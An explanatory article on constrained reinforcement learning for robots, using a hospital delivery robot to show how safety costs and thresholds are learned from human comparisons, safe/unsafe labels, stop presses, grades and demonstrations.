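# Learning robot safety constraints from human comparisons and safe/unsafe judgements

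## Rewards, costs and constraints in robot learning

Constraint learning from human feedback is a group of methods that use people's judgements of a robot's behaviour to work out what the robot must avoid. The robot learns its task by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to raise a numerical score. A second score measures how unsafely it behaves, and training has to keep that score under a limit. Engineers often cannot define the second score by hand, so they estimate it from people's answers to simple questions, such as which of two runs is safer or whether a run is acceptable. Most experiments so far have been in simulation, and in most of them a computer program answers the questions instead of a person.

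The running example is a delivery robot that carries medicines along a hospital corridor from the pharmacy to a ward, past patients, visitors and staff. Ten times a second, its computer reads the state (the robot's position and speed, and the distances to people nearby) and picks an action (a steering angle and a speed). The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps states to actions. One delivery takes a minute, or 600 steps, and its full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, written $\tau$. A segment is a contiguous part of a trajectory.

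Every step produces two numbers. The reward scores progress on the task, here the distance covered towards the ward. The cost scores unsafe behaviour. Suppose for the moment that somebody has managed to write it down: it is 1 at any step where the robot moves faster than half a metre per second within half a metre of a person, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the steps gives the trajectory's total reward $R(\tau)$ and total cost $C(\tau)$. The threshold $d$ is the largest total cost allowed, say 5 unsafe steps per delivery. Constrained reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that solves

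$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)] \le d .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all trajectories the policy might produce, which vary because the people in the corridor move differently each time. Many papers also multiply each step's term by a discount factor that makes later steps count for less, but the examples here leave it out.

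Papers that treat the cost as unknown differ on whether $d$ is known. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume that someone can specify $d$ and that only the cost is unknown. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat both as unknown and train the learned cost so that a total cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

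### The Lagrange multiplier method

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number. The Lagrange multiplier method makes one number out of two by subtracting the cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the multiplier, and it keeps changing that weight during training. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, write it as a short loop:

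1. Train the policy on the combined score $r - \lambda c$.
2. Run the policy and average its total cost over the runs.
3. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average cost} - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and go back to the start.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0, the corridor robot first learns with no penalty for unsafe steps and averages 15 of them per delivery. That is 10 over the threshold, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.0. The next policy averages 9, which is 4 over, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.4. The policy after that averages 3, which is 2 under, so $\lambda$ falls to 1.2.

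If squeezing past a slow walker earns the robot 1.3 units of reward and takes one unsafe step, the manoeuvre's net reward is $1.3 - \lambda$. This is positive at $\lambda = 0$ and at $\lambda = 1.0$. At 1.4 it is $-0.1$, and training discourages the manoeuvre. If $\lambda$ then falls to 1.2, the net reward is positive again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint, which fits because the multiplier rises while the robot exceeds its limit on unsafe steps and falls when the robot stays below it.

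Most of the work on learned constraints runs this loop inside PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the policy's average from that state. The difference from that average is the action's advantage. The combination, PPO-Lagrangian, estimates one advantage for reward, $A^R$, and another for cost, $A^C$, and replaces the usual advantage by

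$$A_t = A^R_t - \lambda A^C_t .$$

The policy update then maximises PPO's standard objective,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by its old one. The clipping removes any incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update. An action with a reward advantage of 0.8 and a cost advantage of 0.7 becomes more probable at $\lambda = 1.0$ (the combined figure is 0.1) and less probable at $\lambda = 1.4$ (it is −0.18). Very little of the PPO code has to change, which probably explains much of the method's popularity.

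The multiplier method is known to react late, overshoot and swing back, and the flip from 1.4 back to 1.2 above is a small example. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that this happens because the multiplier responds to the accumulated sum of past excesses. In one of their simulated tasks, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of step with each other. They damped the swings with a technique from control engineering, making the multiplier also respond to the size of the present excess and to how fast the cost is changing. Even so, the method steers towards a final policy that meets the threshold, and the policies along the way may break it many times.

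Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward would optimise the same thing as using a multiplier if the designer guessed the value at which $\lambda$ settles. But that value depends on how much reward the unsafe steps bring, how crowded the corridor is, and how skilled the robot has become. In the example, a fixed penalty of 1.0 would leave the robot at 9 unsafe steps per delivery, which the designer couldn't tell from the penalty alone. With a multiplier, the designer sets the limit in unsafe steps per delivery, and training determines the weight.

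A driving experiment by Chirra and colleagues illustrates the point, though imperfectly. The reward in their simulator already penalises leaving the road (−1) and collisions (−100), yet a car trained by plain PPO on this reward drove far less safely than one trained with a separate cost and a multiplier. Part of the gap arises because the separate cost also covers speeding and tailgating, which the reward does not penalise.

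### Three kinds of constraint

The average in the constrained problem is a choice, and it is a weaker promise than it sounds. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formal versions of a safety constraint. For learned constraints three broad kinds matter:

- **No violation ever.** The robot takes no unsafe step, with probability 1.
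- **Average cost under a threshold.** $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d$, as above. Single trajectories may go over.
- **A minimum share of acceptable trajectories.** $\mathbb{P}(C(\tau)\le d) \ge 1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of deliveries must stay within the threshold.

Three imaginary policies for the corridor robot show how the second and third differ. Each policy makes 100 deliveries, and the threshold is 5 unsafe steps.

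| Policy | Unsafe steps | Average | Share within threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 in every delivery | 5 | 100% |
| B | none in 90 deliveries, 50 in each of the other 10 | 5 | 90% |
| C | none in 96 deliveries, 200 in each of the other 4 | 8 | 96% |

Policy B meets the average constraint exactly, even though one delivery in ten reaches ten times the threshold. Policy C fails the average constraint but passes a 95% requirement, because that requirement depends only on the share of deliveries within the threshold, not on how far the rest exceed it. None of the three policies satisfies the strictest kind of constraint.

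Even an optimal policy can produce this spread. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example with two actions: going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops the damage. If average damage may be at most $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For $c = 5$ that probability is 5/6, so the chance of six or more units of damage is $(5/6)^6$, about 33%, and the chance of ten or more is 16%. A policy that is optimal under the correct average constraint therefore does more than five units of damage in about a third of its runs. If damage must instead stay within five units with probability one, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then goes right.

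The three kinds of constraint are related. Cost is never negative here, so the average can be zero only if essentially every trajectory has zero cost. Setting $d = 0$ therefore turns the average constraint into the strictest kind. Wachi and colleagues also use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the average number of unsafe steps. If the corridor robot averages no more than 0.05 unsafe steps per delivery, at least 95% of its deliveries contain none. However, this rule also rejects some policies that meet the 95% target. A policy with no unsafe steps in 96% of deliveries but 200 in each of the rest averages 8 per delivery, which is 160 times the limit.

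Constraints on the average total cost are still common because they are mathematically convenient. The average total cost is a sum of per-step averages, just like the reward, so the two combine into $r - \lambda c$, which any standard algorithm can optimize. The probability that a whole trajectory stays acceptable does not split into steps in this way, and Wachi and colleagues report that most earlier work on it relied on approximations or strong assumptions.

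*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) states the average and the probabilistic constraints side by side, notes that they are not equivalent, and gives a training method that covers both. The method scores each trajectory as a whole, essentially 1 if the robot stayed in the safe set throughout and 0 if it did not, and uses complete runs to estimate how changing the policy would change the average score. Policies trained this way in simulation were transferred directly to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The theory bounds violations during training, but the hardware experiments do not meet all of its assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. The constraint is specified by engineers, not learned from people.

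### Learning a cost from people's comparisons

The corridor robot's cost was easy to write only because the example left out most of what matters. Half a metre may be enough distance for a nurse who has seen the robot coming but too little for a patient on crutches. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whatever its task. People take this for granted and so forget to specify it, and it is awkward to formalise even when they remember. Kim and colleagues' own solution is to infer constraints from expert demonstrations. According to Chirra and colleagues, a cost for driving would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, on which people disagree, and take account of every other vehicle in the scene.

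Their simulator shows what a handwritten rule looks like in practice. A car counts as too close if

$$\exp\left(-b\,(c_1 d_x^2 + c_2 d_y^2) + ba\right) \ge 0.4,$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the sideways and lengthwise distances, $a = 0.01$, $b = 30$, $c_1 = 10$ and $c_2 = 2$. Worked out, this is an ellipse around the car a little more than twice as long as it is wide. It takes five tuned constants to express "too close", and it still makes no allowance for relative speed.

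People find it easier to compare two recordings than to supply such constants. To turn comparisons into a cost, researchers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts a difference in scores into a probability of preference. For safety comparisons, where the lower cost wins, it reads

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ judged safer than } \tau_2) = \frac{e^{-C(\tau_1)}}{e^{-C(\tau_1)}+e^{-C(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(\tau_2)-C(\tau_1))}} .$$

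Suppose a learned cost function gives one delivery a total cost of 2 and another a total of 3.5. From the difference of 1.5, the model predicts that a person will call the first one safer with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, about 82%. Equal totals give 50%. Training adjusts the cost function, usually a neural network, to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The loss for each answer is minus the natural logarithm of its predicted probability, which is 0.20 if the person chose the first delivery and 1.70 if they chose the second. Only the difference enters the formula, so totals of 102 and 103.5 would also predict 82%, and comparisons alone therefore can't determine the cost threshold between safe and unsafe. For task comparisons, the same formula applies to rewards, except that the delivery with the higher total is more likely to be preferred.

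Separate rewards and costs were first learned in this way for language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to label each chatbot answer as safe or unsafe, where safe meant posing no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The same workers ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, both using the Bradley–Terry formula. They also trained the cost model on the safety labels, treating each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that has a cost of zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe. Under this model, an answer with a cost of 1 has a 73% chance of being labelled unsafe.

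Dai and colleagues then fine-tuned the model using a Lagrange multiplier. They first wrote their constraint as a requirement that every answer be safe. They judged this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so here too an average constraint was adopted for convenience, in this case a limit on the average cost plus an adjustable margin. After three rounds of training, human evaluators rated the model both more helpful and less harmful than the original, and updating the multiplier during training balanced the two aims better than a fixed weighting did. Some later methods have returned to stricter constraints. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

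This idea is harder to apply to robots. A chatbot's answer can be treated as a single decision with a single cost, but the corridor robot makes 600 decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, argue that errors in the learned reward and cost accumulate over such long runs. If a cost function is off by 0.01 per step, always in the same direction, it is off by 6 over a delivery, which is more than the entire threshold.

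### Test suites and simulated labels

Researchers can measure how far a learned cost departs from the true one in simulated test suites, where a true cost exists. The best known began as Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and continues as *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), built at Peking University. Its simple robots move about a plane. Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo came from the original suite, and a racing car and an "ant" were added later. In the Goal task the robot drives to a series of target positions, in Push it moves a box to them, in Button it presses the highlighted button among several, and in Circle it follows a circle without leaving a permitted zone. The names of the obstacles recur across the literature. Hazards are areas the robot should not enter, vases are fragile objects, pillars are large fixed cylinders and gremlins are objects that move.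 In the experiments of Li and colleagues, each collision adds 1 to the cost, and episodes last 1,000 steps. In a separate set of tasks, simulated bodies run as fast as they can under a speed limit. Chirra and colleagues set this limit at half the top speed that the same body reaches when trained without any constraint.

The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes Bullet Safety Gym as a variant of Safety Gym that uses a different physics engine, PyBullet, and has more tasks and more robots, including rolling balls and drones. Driving simulators include MetaDrive, which Gong and colleagues use, and the smaller Driver, which has the elliptical rule above. In Driver, a car has to change lanes, get past a blocked road or overtake into oncoming traffic.

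Cost figures from these suites mean little without their thresholds. For the Point robot's Goal task, Chirra and colleagues allow a cost of 40 and Li and colleagues allow 20, so a policy that averages 30 meets the first limit but exceeds the second. A stricter threshold can also reduce task performance. In Push, Li and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost, as an oracle to compare with the learned costs. Its return (total reward) was 4.77 with a threshold of 35 and 1.81 with a threshold of 20.

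Because the simulator computes the true cost at every step, a short program can replace the human judge. For a safety comparison, it adds up the cost of each trajectory and picks the one with the lower total. For a safety label, it checks whether a trajectory's total cost stays within the threshold. Li and colleagues produce all their robot and driving labels this way, with a budget of 20,000 queries per method, of which 18,000 are on trajectories collected beforehand and 2,000 are made during training. Gong and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of segments from existing recordings and label them the same way.

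Papers that use the same vocabulary label segments by different rules. Chirra and colleagues call a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step, while Gong and colleagues shrink the threshold in proportion to the segment's length. If the corridor robot is allowed 5 unsafe steps in 600, a segment of 120 steps may contain one. A segment with exactly one unsafe step is therefore unsafe under Chirra's rule and safe under Gong's. The proportional rule makes sense because if every segment of a delivery passes, the whole delivery passes. However, it is stricter than the original threshold, since a delivery with only three unsafe steps, all within the same few seconds, contains a segment that fails.

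Simulated labels are easy to produce and repeat, and researchers can check the learned cost against the true one. They are also much more accurate than human labels. A program that compares totals will always separate 20 unsafe steps from 21, while a person watching two one-minute recordings may well see no difference. Both Chirra and colleagues and Li and colleagues list the absence of human error among the limitations of their work. Success with simulated labels shows that a method can recover a cost from nearly perfect answers, but not how well it would work with human ones. When Gong and colleagues collected human judgements for two driving tasks, they had no true cost to score the results against, so people had to judge the finished policies as well.

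## What to ask people: better, safer or acceptable

Suppose a nurse watches recordings of the corridor robot and answers questions about them. The answer to "Which delivery went better?" is a task comparison, which helps to estimate the reward. The answer to "Which delivery was safer?" is a safety comparison. The answer to "Was this delivery acceptable?" is a safety label, which the nurse can give to a whole trajectory or to each segment. The nurse could also sort deliveries into ordered grades such as bad, neutral and good, or press a button while watching whenever the robot should stop.

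| Answer | What it reveals | What it leaves open | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task comparison | Which run did the task better | Anything about safety | Two recordings for one answer |
| Safety comparison | Which run was less dangerous | Whether either was acceptable | Two recordings for one answer, and a hard choice if they are close |
| Safety label on a trajectory | Which side of the limit the run falls on | Which moment was at fault, and how bad it was | One recording for one answer |
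| Safety label on a segment | Roughly when the trouble happened | How bad it was | Several answers per recording |
| Ordered grade | Roughly how bad the run was | How far apart the grades are | One recording for one answer, plus keeping the grades steady |
| Pressing stop | When the person lost confidence | Why, and what would have happened next | Constant attention |

Each of these answers gives little information by itself. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) calls this an important limitation of comparisons, because a comparison yields one choice between whole trajectories, while a demonstration shows what a person would do at every time step. For the corridor robot, one yes-or-no answer covers 1,200 steps of behaviour.

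### Why comparisons cannot set a limit

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two costs. Add a constant $k$ to the cost of every trajectory, and the difference becomes

$$(C(\tau_2)+k)-(C(\tau_1)+k)=C(\tau_2)-C(\tau_1).$$

Every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the training loss on every recorded answer. More comparisons don't help, however accurate they are.

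Suppose one candidate cost function gives three deliveries costs of 1, 3 and 6, and another gives them 11, 13 and 16. Both predict that 88% of people will call the first delivery safer than the second, and that 95% will call the second safer than the third. But with a threshold of 5, two of the deliveries are acceptable under the first function and none are under the second. If the first function is right and training settles on the second, the robot may learn to stay in the pharmacy. If the second is right and training settles on the first, the robot's true cost will be more than twice the limit while its estimated cost is well below it.

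A neural network that scores single steps can easily make this error, because a shift of 10 over 600 steps is less than 0.02 per step. Among comparisons, only those between runs of different lengths would expose it, because the longer run would accumulate more of the extra cost. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this kind of ambiguity in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data.

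Comparisons reveal even less when the answers are perfect. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a difference in cost from how often people disagree about which option is safer. If 88% call one delivery safer, the costs differ by 2. A program that always picks the delivery with the lower true cost gives the same answer every time, so its answers reveal only the order of the costs. Costs of 1, 3 and 600 would fit those answers as well as 1, 3 and 6.

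### The imaginary trajectory at the threshold

Safety labels supply the missing zero point. Li and colleagues extend to trajectories the device that Dai and colleagues used for chatbot answers. They imagine a trajectory $\tau_{\text{th}}$ whose true cost is exactly the threshold $d$, and they fix its learned cost, $\hat C(\tau_{\text{th}})$, at zero. Someone who calls $\tau$ safe is then judging it safer than $\tau_{\text{th}}$, and the usual formula gives

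$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \frac{e^{-\hat C(\tau)}}{e^{-\hat C(\tau)}+e^{-\hat C(\tau_{\text{th}})}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C(\tau)}} = \sigma(-\hat C(\tau)),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function. The middle step uses $\hat C(\tau_{\text{th}})=0$. A trajectory with a learned cost of zero has an even chance of either label, a negative cost makes "safe" more likely, and a positive cost makes "unsafe" more likely.

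Safe/unsafe labels can distinguish the two cost functions that no comparison could separate. Relative to the threshold of 5, the first function gives the three deliveries costs of −4, −2 and 1, and the second gives them 6, 8 and 11. Suppose the nurse labels the deliveries safe, safe and unsafe. The first function gives these labels probabilities of 98%, 88% and 73%, for a total loss of 0.46. The second gives the two "safe" labels probabilities of 0.25% and 0.03%, for a total loss of 14.

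The labels have to include both safe and unsafe judgements, though. If the nurse calls every delivery safe, training can always reduce the loss by lowering all the costs. No unsafe label limits how far they fall, so the zero point isn't fixed. Recordings from a robot that is already careful are therefore a poor source of labels unless they are mixed with some worse runs.

Labels and comparisons can conflict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example with chatbot answers. One answer is very safe, with its cost fixed at −0.9. People also label a second answer safe, but always rank it as more harmful than the first. Each comparison pushes the second answer's cost up, while its label pushes it down. Five answers form ten pairs, so there are two comparisons for every label. At that ratio, the loss is lowest when the second answer's cost is about +0.1, and the cost model treats it as unsafe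 despite its label. If training could also lower the first answer's cost, it could satisfy both the comparisons and the label, so the danger is greatest when the model's design limits how negative a cost can be.

### Unsafe at any moment, or unsafe overall

Chirra and colleagues chose their any-moment rule, under which one unsafe step makes a whole segment unsafe, because they expected it to produce more consistent answers from people than counting the unsafe states or leaving the verdict to the evaluator's judgement. They based this expectation on earlier work and did not test it.

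It is still plausible, because under the any-moment rule two nurses only have to agree on whether some moment was unsafe. To judge whether the delivery was unsafe overall, they also have to agree on how to weigh two near misses against 50 seconds of good driving.

Labels made with the any-moment rule don't record how severe a violation was. A robot that passes a visitor at 49 centimetres for a tenth of a second gets the same label as one that knocks the visitor over. The rule also makes the limit stricter. A delivery with three unsafe steps is within the threshold of 5, but the rule labels it unsafe. Fitting the sigmoid formula to such labels would put the zero point at no unsafe steps. Chirra and colleagues avoid this because they use the labels to work out which individual steps are unsafe, and they take the threshold as given.

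The rule also works badly on long recordings. If each 12-second segment of a one-minute delivery independently has a 50% chance of containing an unsafe step, only one delivery in 32 will be free of unsafe steps, and the nurse will answer "unsafe" almost every time. Chirra and colleagues therefore show the evaluator the whole trajectory, cut it into segments and ask about each one, choosing shorter segments where runs are long and violations rare. The uncertainty about which step was at fault disappears completely only when each segment is a single step, and a one-minute delivery would then need 600 answers.

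Questionnaires from robot trials can also combine separate concerns in one statement. In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), people who had met a robot head-on rated statements that included "The robot maintained a safe and comfortable distance at all times". "At all times" means that a single lapse makes the statement false. But because the statement combines "safe" and "comfortable", a low score could come from someone who feared a collision or someone who only felt crowded, and an engineer would want to treat those complaints differently. A separate statement about near collisions helps to distinguish them.

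### How well people agree

In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) had 49 people rate robots moving among pedestrians. Raters watched videos showing the scene from above, read a line about the robot's task, and gave their rating on a slider that ran from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Everyone got the same 15 control questions, five of them twice.

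Fifteen people did not finish the control questions. The researchers scored the other 34 with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The thresholds were only 0.1 for agreement with oneself and 0.2 for agreement with the group's average, but 12 people failed, which left 22. That is a high failure rate for such lenient tests, although five repeated questions provide little evidence for judging anyone, as Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues acknowledge, and the slider measured overall quality, of which safety is only a part.

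Removing people whose answers are far from the average makes the data more consistent, but is questionable when the aim is to learn a safety constraint. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have been more cautious, and a hospital might want to keep the cautious answers.

Agreement can be much higher when the criterion is clear. For a robot that steers an endoscope, *EndoRSI* (2026) reports that the live record and an outside evaluator agreed on the task outcome, which was visible, in all 546 videos. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests safety, but for AI agents that operate computers. Two annotators independently applied a written safety criterion for each case and agreed on 210 of 216 trajectories. Neither result concerns robot safety, and none of these studies compared different wordings on the same recordings, so the benefit of a written criterion for robots is a reasonable guess.

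Acceptability ratings are less useful for learning a constraint when they barely vary. In *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), physicians at Sant'Andrea Hospital watched ten videos of a simulated hospital robot. Their average acceptance was about 82%, whatever the scenario. They tolerated a robot that stopped in the middle of a crowd during an emergency and one that blocked a person's way in a narrow corridor. The paper presents this as a good sign for hospital robots, but such similar ratings between videos give little idea of where the limit of acceptable behaviour lies. People may also be more forgiving of a robot on a screen than of one coming towards them.

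People's standards can shift as the robot improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that whether trainers approve of a decision depends partly on how the learner currently behaves. After a morning of watching a clumsy robot, a nurse may accept a delivery that they would reject in the afternoon, once the robot has improved. This matters less for comparisons, because the nurse judges both recordings by the same standard, but for labels it shifts the line between safe and unsafe. Asking people to label a few old recordings again would reveal the shift.

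### Pressing stop

A stop button collects feedback without asking anything. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the chance that a supervisor presses it in state $s$, while the robot follows policy $\pi$, as

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\left(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\middle|\, s_0=s,\pi\right]\right).$$

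The sum is the danger the supervisor expects from now on, with later danger counting for less. Both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how cautious the supervisor is. Suppose a collision with a cost of 1 is ten steps away and $\alpha=1$. The probability that the supervisor presses stop is 56% if $\gamma=0.98$, 29% if $\gamma=0.9$, and 3% if $\gamma=0.7$.

In this model, the probability of a stop is zero when the supervisor expects no danger, which gives the model a zero point that comparisons lack. But $\alpha$ and the cost appear only as a product, so a nervous supervisor watching mild hazards can produce the same stops as a calm one watching severe hazards. The size of the cost therefore stays unknown unless someone measures the supervisor's caution separately.

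Poletti and colleagues tested the model on 100 volunteers, who watched nine videos of a simulated robot that collided at most once in 5,000 steps. The volunteers said whether they would stop the robot and, if so, at which step. In some videos, their stop times differed by hundreds of steps. For three of the four videos plotted, some value of $\gamma$ brought the model close to the median stop time, but a model fitted to the median still mispredicts many individual stop times.

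People also press the button for reasons other than danger. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. The participants could take over control, and they tended to do so after progress had stalled. Compared with the best available action, the robot's action was about as good when they took over as when they didn't. If the corridor robot counted each such intervention as a safety violation, it would learn that hesitating is dangerous. *MILE* (2025) models interventions as also depending on the effort of stepping in and on what the person expects the robot to do next.

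People's silence is also ambiguous. Poletti and colleagues' learner treats a run that no one stops as evidence of safety, but *DQN-TAMER* (2018) lists ways people fail to respond: they react late, miss events, differ widely in how often they give feedback, and leave before training ends.

A stop also gives limited information about the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats it as a comparison between the run up to the stop and the same run continued. The shared beginning cancels, so the answer concerns only the states that would have followed. A comparison between two separate runs can include states from anywhere, and the paper proves that all possible comparisons together leave strictly fewer candidate rewards than all possible stops. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes emergency stops as feedback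 that can supplement other types but isn't enough on its own to learn a reward.

### Grades, and the gaps between them

Ordered grades, such as good, neutral and bad, recover some of the information about severity that yes-or-no labels leave out. Three grades have two boundaries, each represented by an imaginary trajectory. If the boundary between good and neutral is at a cost of 0 and the one between neutral and bad is at 3, a delivery with a cost of 1 has a 27% chance of being graded good, 61% neutral and 12% bad. The distance between the boundaries also has to be learned, and someone still has to decide whether "neutral" counts as acceptable. Researchers have collected such grades from people wearing an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the legs.

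Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, go further and ask how large the gaps between the groups are. Their complaint about the Bradley–Terry model is that it treats every preference alike. If one route is fine, a second is bad and a third is slightly worse than the second, three plain comparisons give no hint that the first gap is the important one. They therefore subtract a margin $m$ from the preferred side:

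$$P(\tau_i \text{ preferred to } \tau_j)=\sigma\big(\beta(\bar r_i-\bar r_j)-m\big).$$

Here $\bar r$ is a trajectory's average reward per step, including penalties for breaking constraints, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the choices are. If the scaled difference in reward is 1 and there is no margin, the formula gives the recorded preference a probability of 73%. A margin of 3 lowers that to 12%, and training has to increase the scaled difference to 4 to restore the 73%. A large margin between two groups therefore leads training to put a large penalty on whatever distinguishes them.

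The person sorts trajectories into groups and states the gaps between groups only as ratios. In one simulation, a point moves towards a goal past two forbidden regions, which have true penalties of 10 and 100. Papadimitriou and Brown used 60 trajectories in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad), so 180 sorting decisions produced 10,800 ordered pairs. Without margins, their method identified both forbidden regions, while ordinary Bayesian preference learning also penalised features that deserved no penalty. They then gave the method a ratio, with the second gap about four times the first. It tried different margins until the inferred rewards reproduced that ratio, and its penalties moved closer to the true ones. A simulated robot arm, with penalties of 20 and 100, gave a similar result. No people took part in these tests. The trajectories came from trained policies, and the ratios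 reflected the true rewards. It remains unknown whether a nurse could say that one gap is four times another.

Margins do not solve the shift problem. A constant added to every trajectory's penalty cancels before the margin is subtracted, so a learner using margins can distinguish penalties of 1, 3 and 6 from 1, 3 and 100, but not from 11, 13 and 16. Papadimitriou and Brown fix the zero point by assuming that the task reward is known and that each feature of the environment either is or is not a constraint, so a trajectory that touches no constrained feature has a penalty of exactly zero.

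### Showing instead of judging

The nurse could steer the robot through some good deliveries instead of judging the ones it makes itself. A demonstration includes an action at every step, and methods for learning constraints from demonstrations are older than those that use comparisons. These methods assume that if an expert took the long way round when a quicker route was open, the quicker route must be unsafe. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generate trajectories that would have done the task more efficiently than the expert's, treat them as unsafe, and search for a forbidden region consistent with both sets.

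The inference works only if the expert's goal is known, since otherwise there is no way to tell which routes were better. It also tends to forbid too much. Kim and colleagues explain that a method which looks for whatever separates the expert from the learner is rewarded for ruling out every state the expert never visited. If the nurse always uses the left-hand corridor, the right-hand one becomes forbidden. Kim and colleagues counter this with demonstrations of several tasks, which cover more of the building. But identifying the constraint completely would take as many independent expert policies as there are pairs of state and action, and each policy would have to go right up to the limit the constraint sets. A toy map with 100 positions and four moves would need 400 policies. They regard full recovery as the wrong goal and aim instead for safe behaviour on tasks like those demonstrated.

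Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use a very cautious method that does not need known rewards. It allows only behaviour whose average features match some mixture of the demonstrated policies. If each of those policies meets a constraint on average, any mixture of them does too. For example, if one policy averages 2 unsafe steps per delivery and another averages 4, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between them averages 3. They prove that, without further assumptions, this is the largest set of behaviour that is certain to be safe. Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to recombining old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, explicitly balance caution against allowing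 trajectories that earn more reward but may include unsafe steps.

Comparisons and labels cover unsafe behaviour directly. Papadimitriou and Brown compared their method with a demonstration-based one on two simulated running bodies that were not supposed to pass a point 8 units ahead in one case and 10 in the other. From 100 good and 100 bad runs, their method located that point with mean squared errors of 0.07 and 0.20. The demonstration-based method, given 200 good runs, had errors of 70 and 103 because it tended to place the limit near the starting line. The comparison was uneven because only their method was given runs labelled as bad, but the ability to use such runs is the advantage of comparisons and labels.

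People also find judging easier than demonstrating. Bıyık notes that good demonstrations are hard to give because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints to coordinate, and human attention is limited. But someone has to produce the bad runs that people judge. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues could record dangerous trajectories only in simulation, for safety and ethical reasons.

### Why a limit carries over to new tasks

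Whichever questions people answer, engineers can store the result as a penalty inside the reward or as a separate constraint. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, compared the two in a driving simulator. A bandit problem is one in which the learner picks from a fixed set of options and receives feedback on each pick. Here the options were ready-made driving controllers. Each has a vector of features $x$, a known reward $\theta^\top x$ and an unknown constraint value $\phi^\top x$, and the aim is to find

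$$\max_x\ \theta^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi^\top x\le 0 .$$

An unknown threshold becomes a constant shift in $\phi^\top x$, which is the same device as giving the imaginary trajectory a cost of zero.

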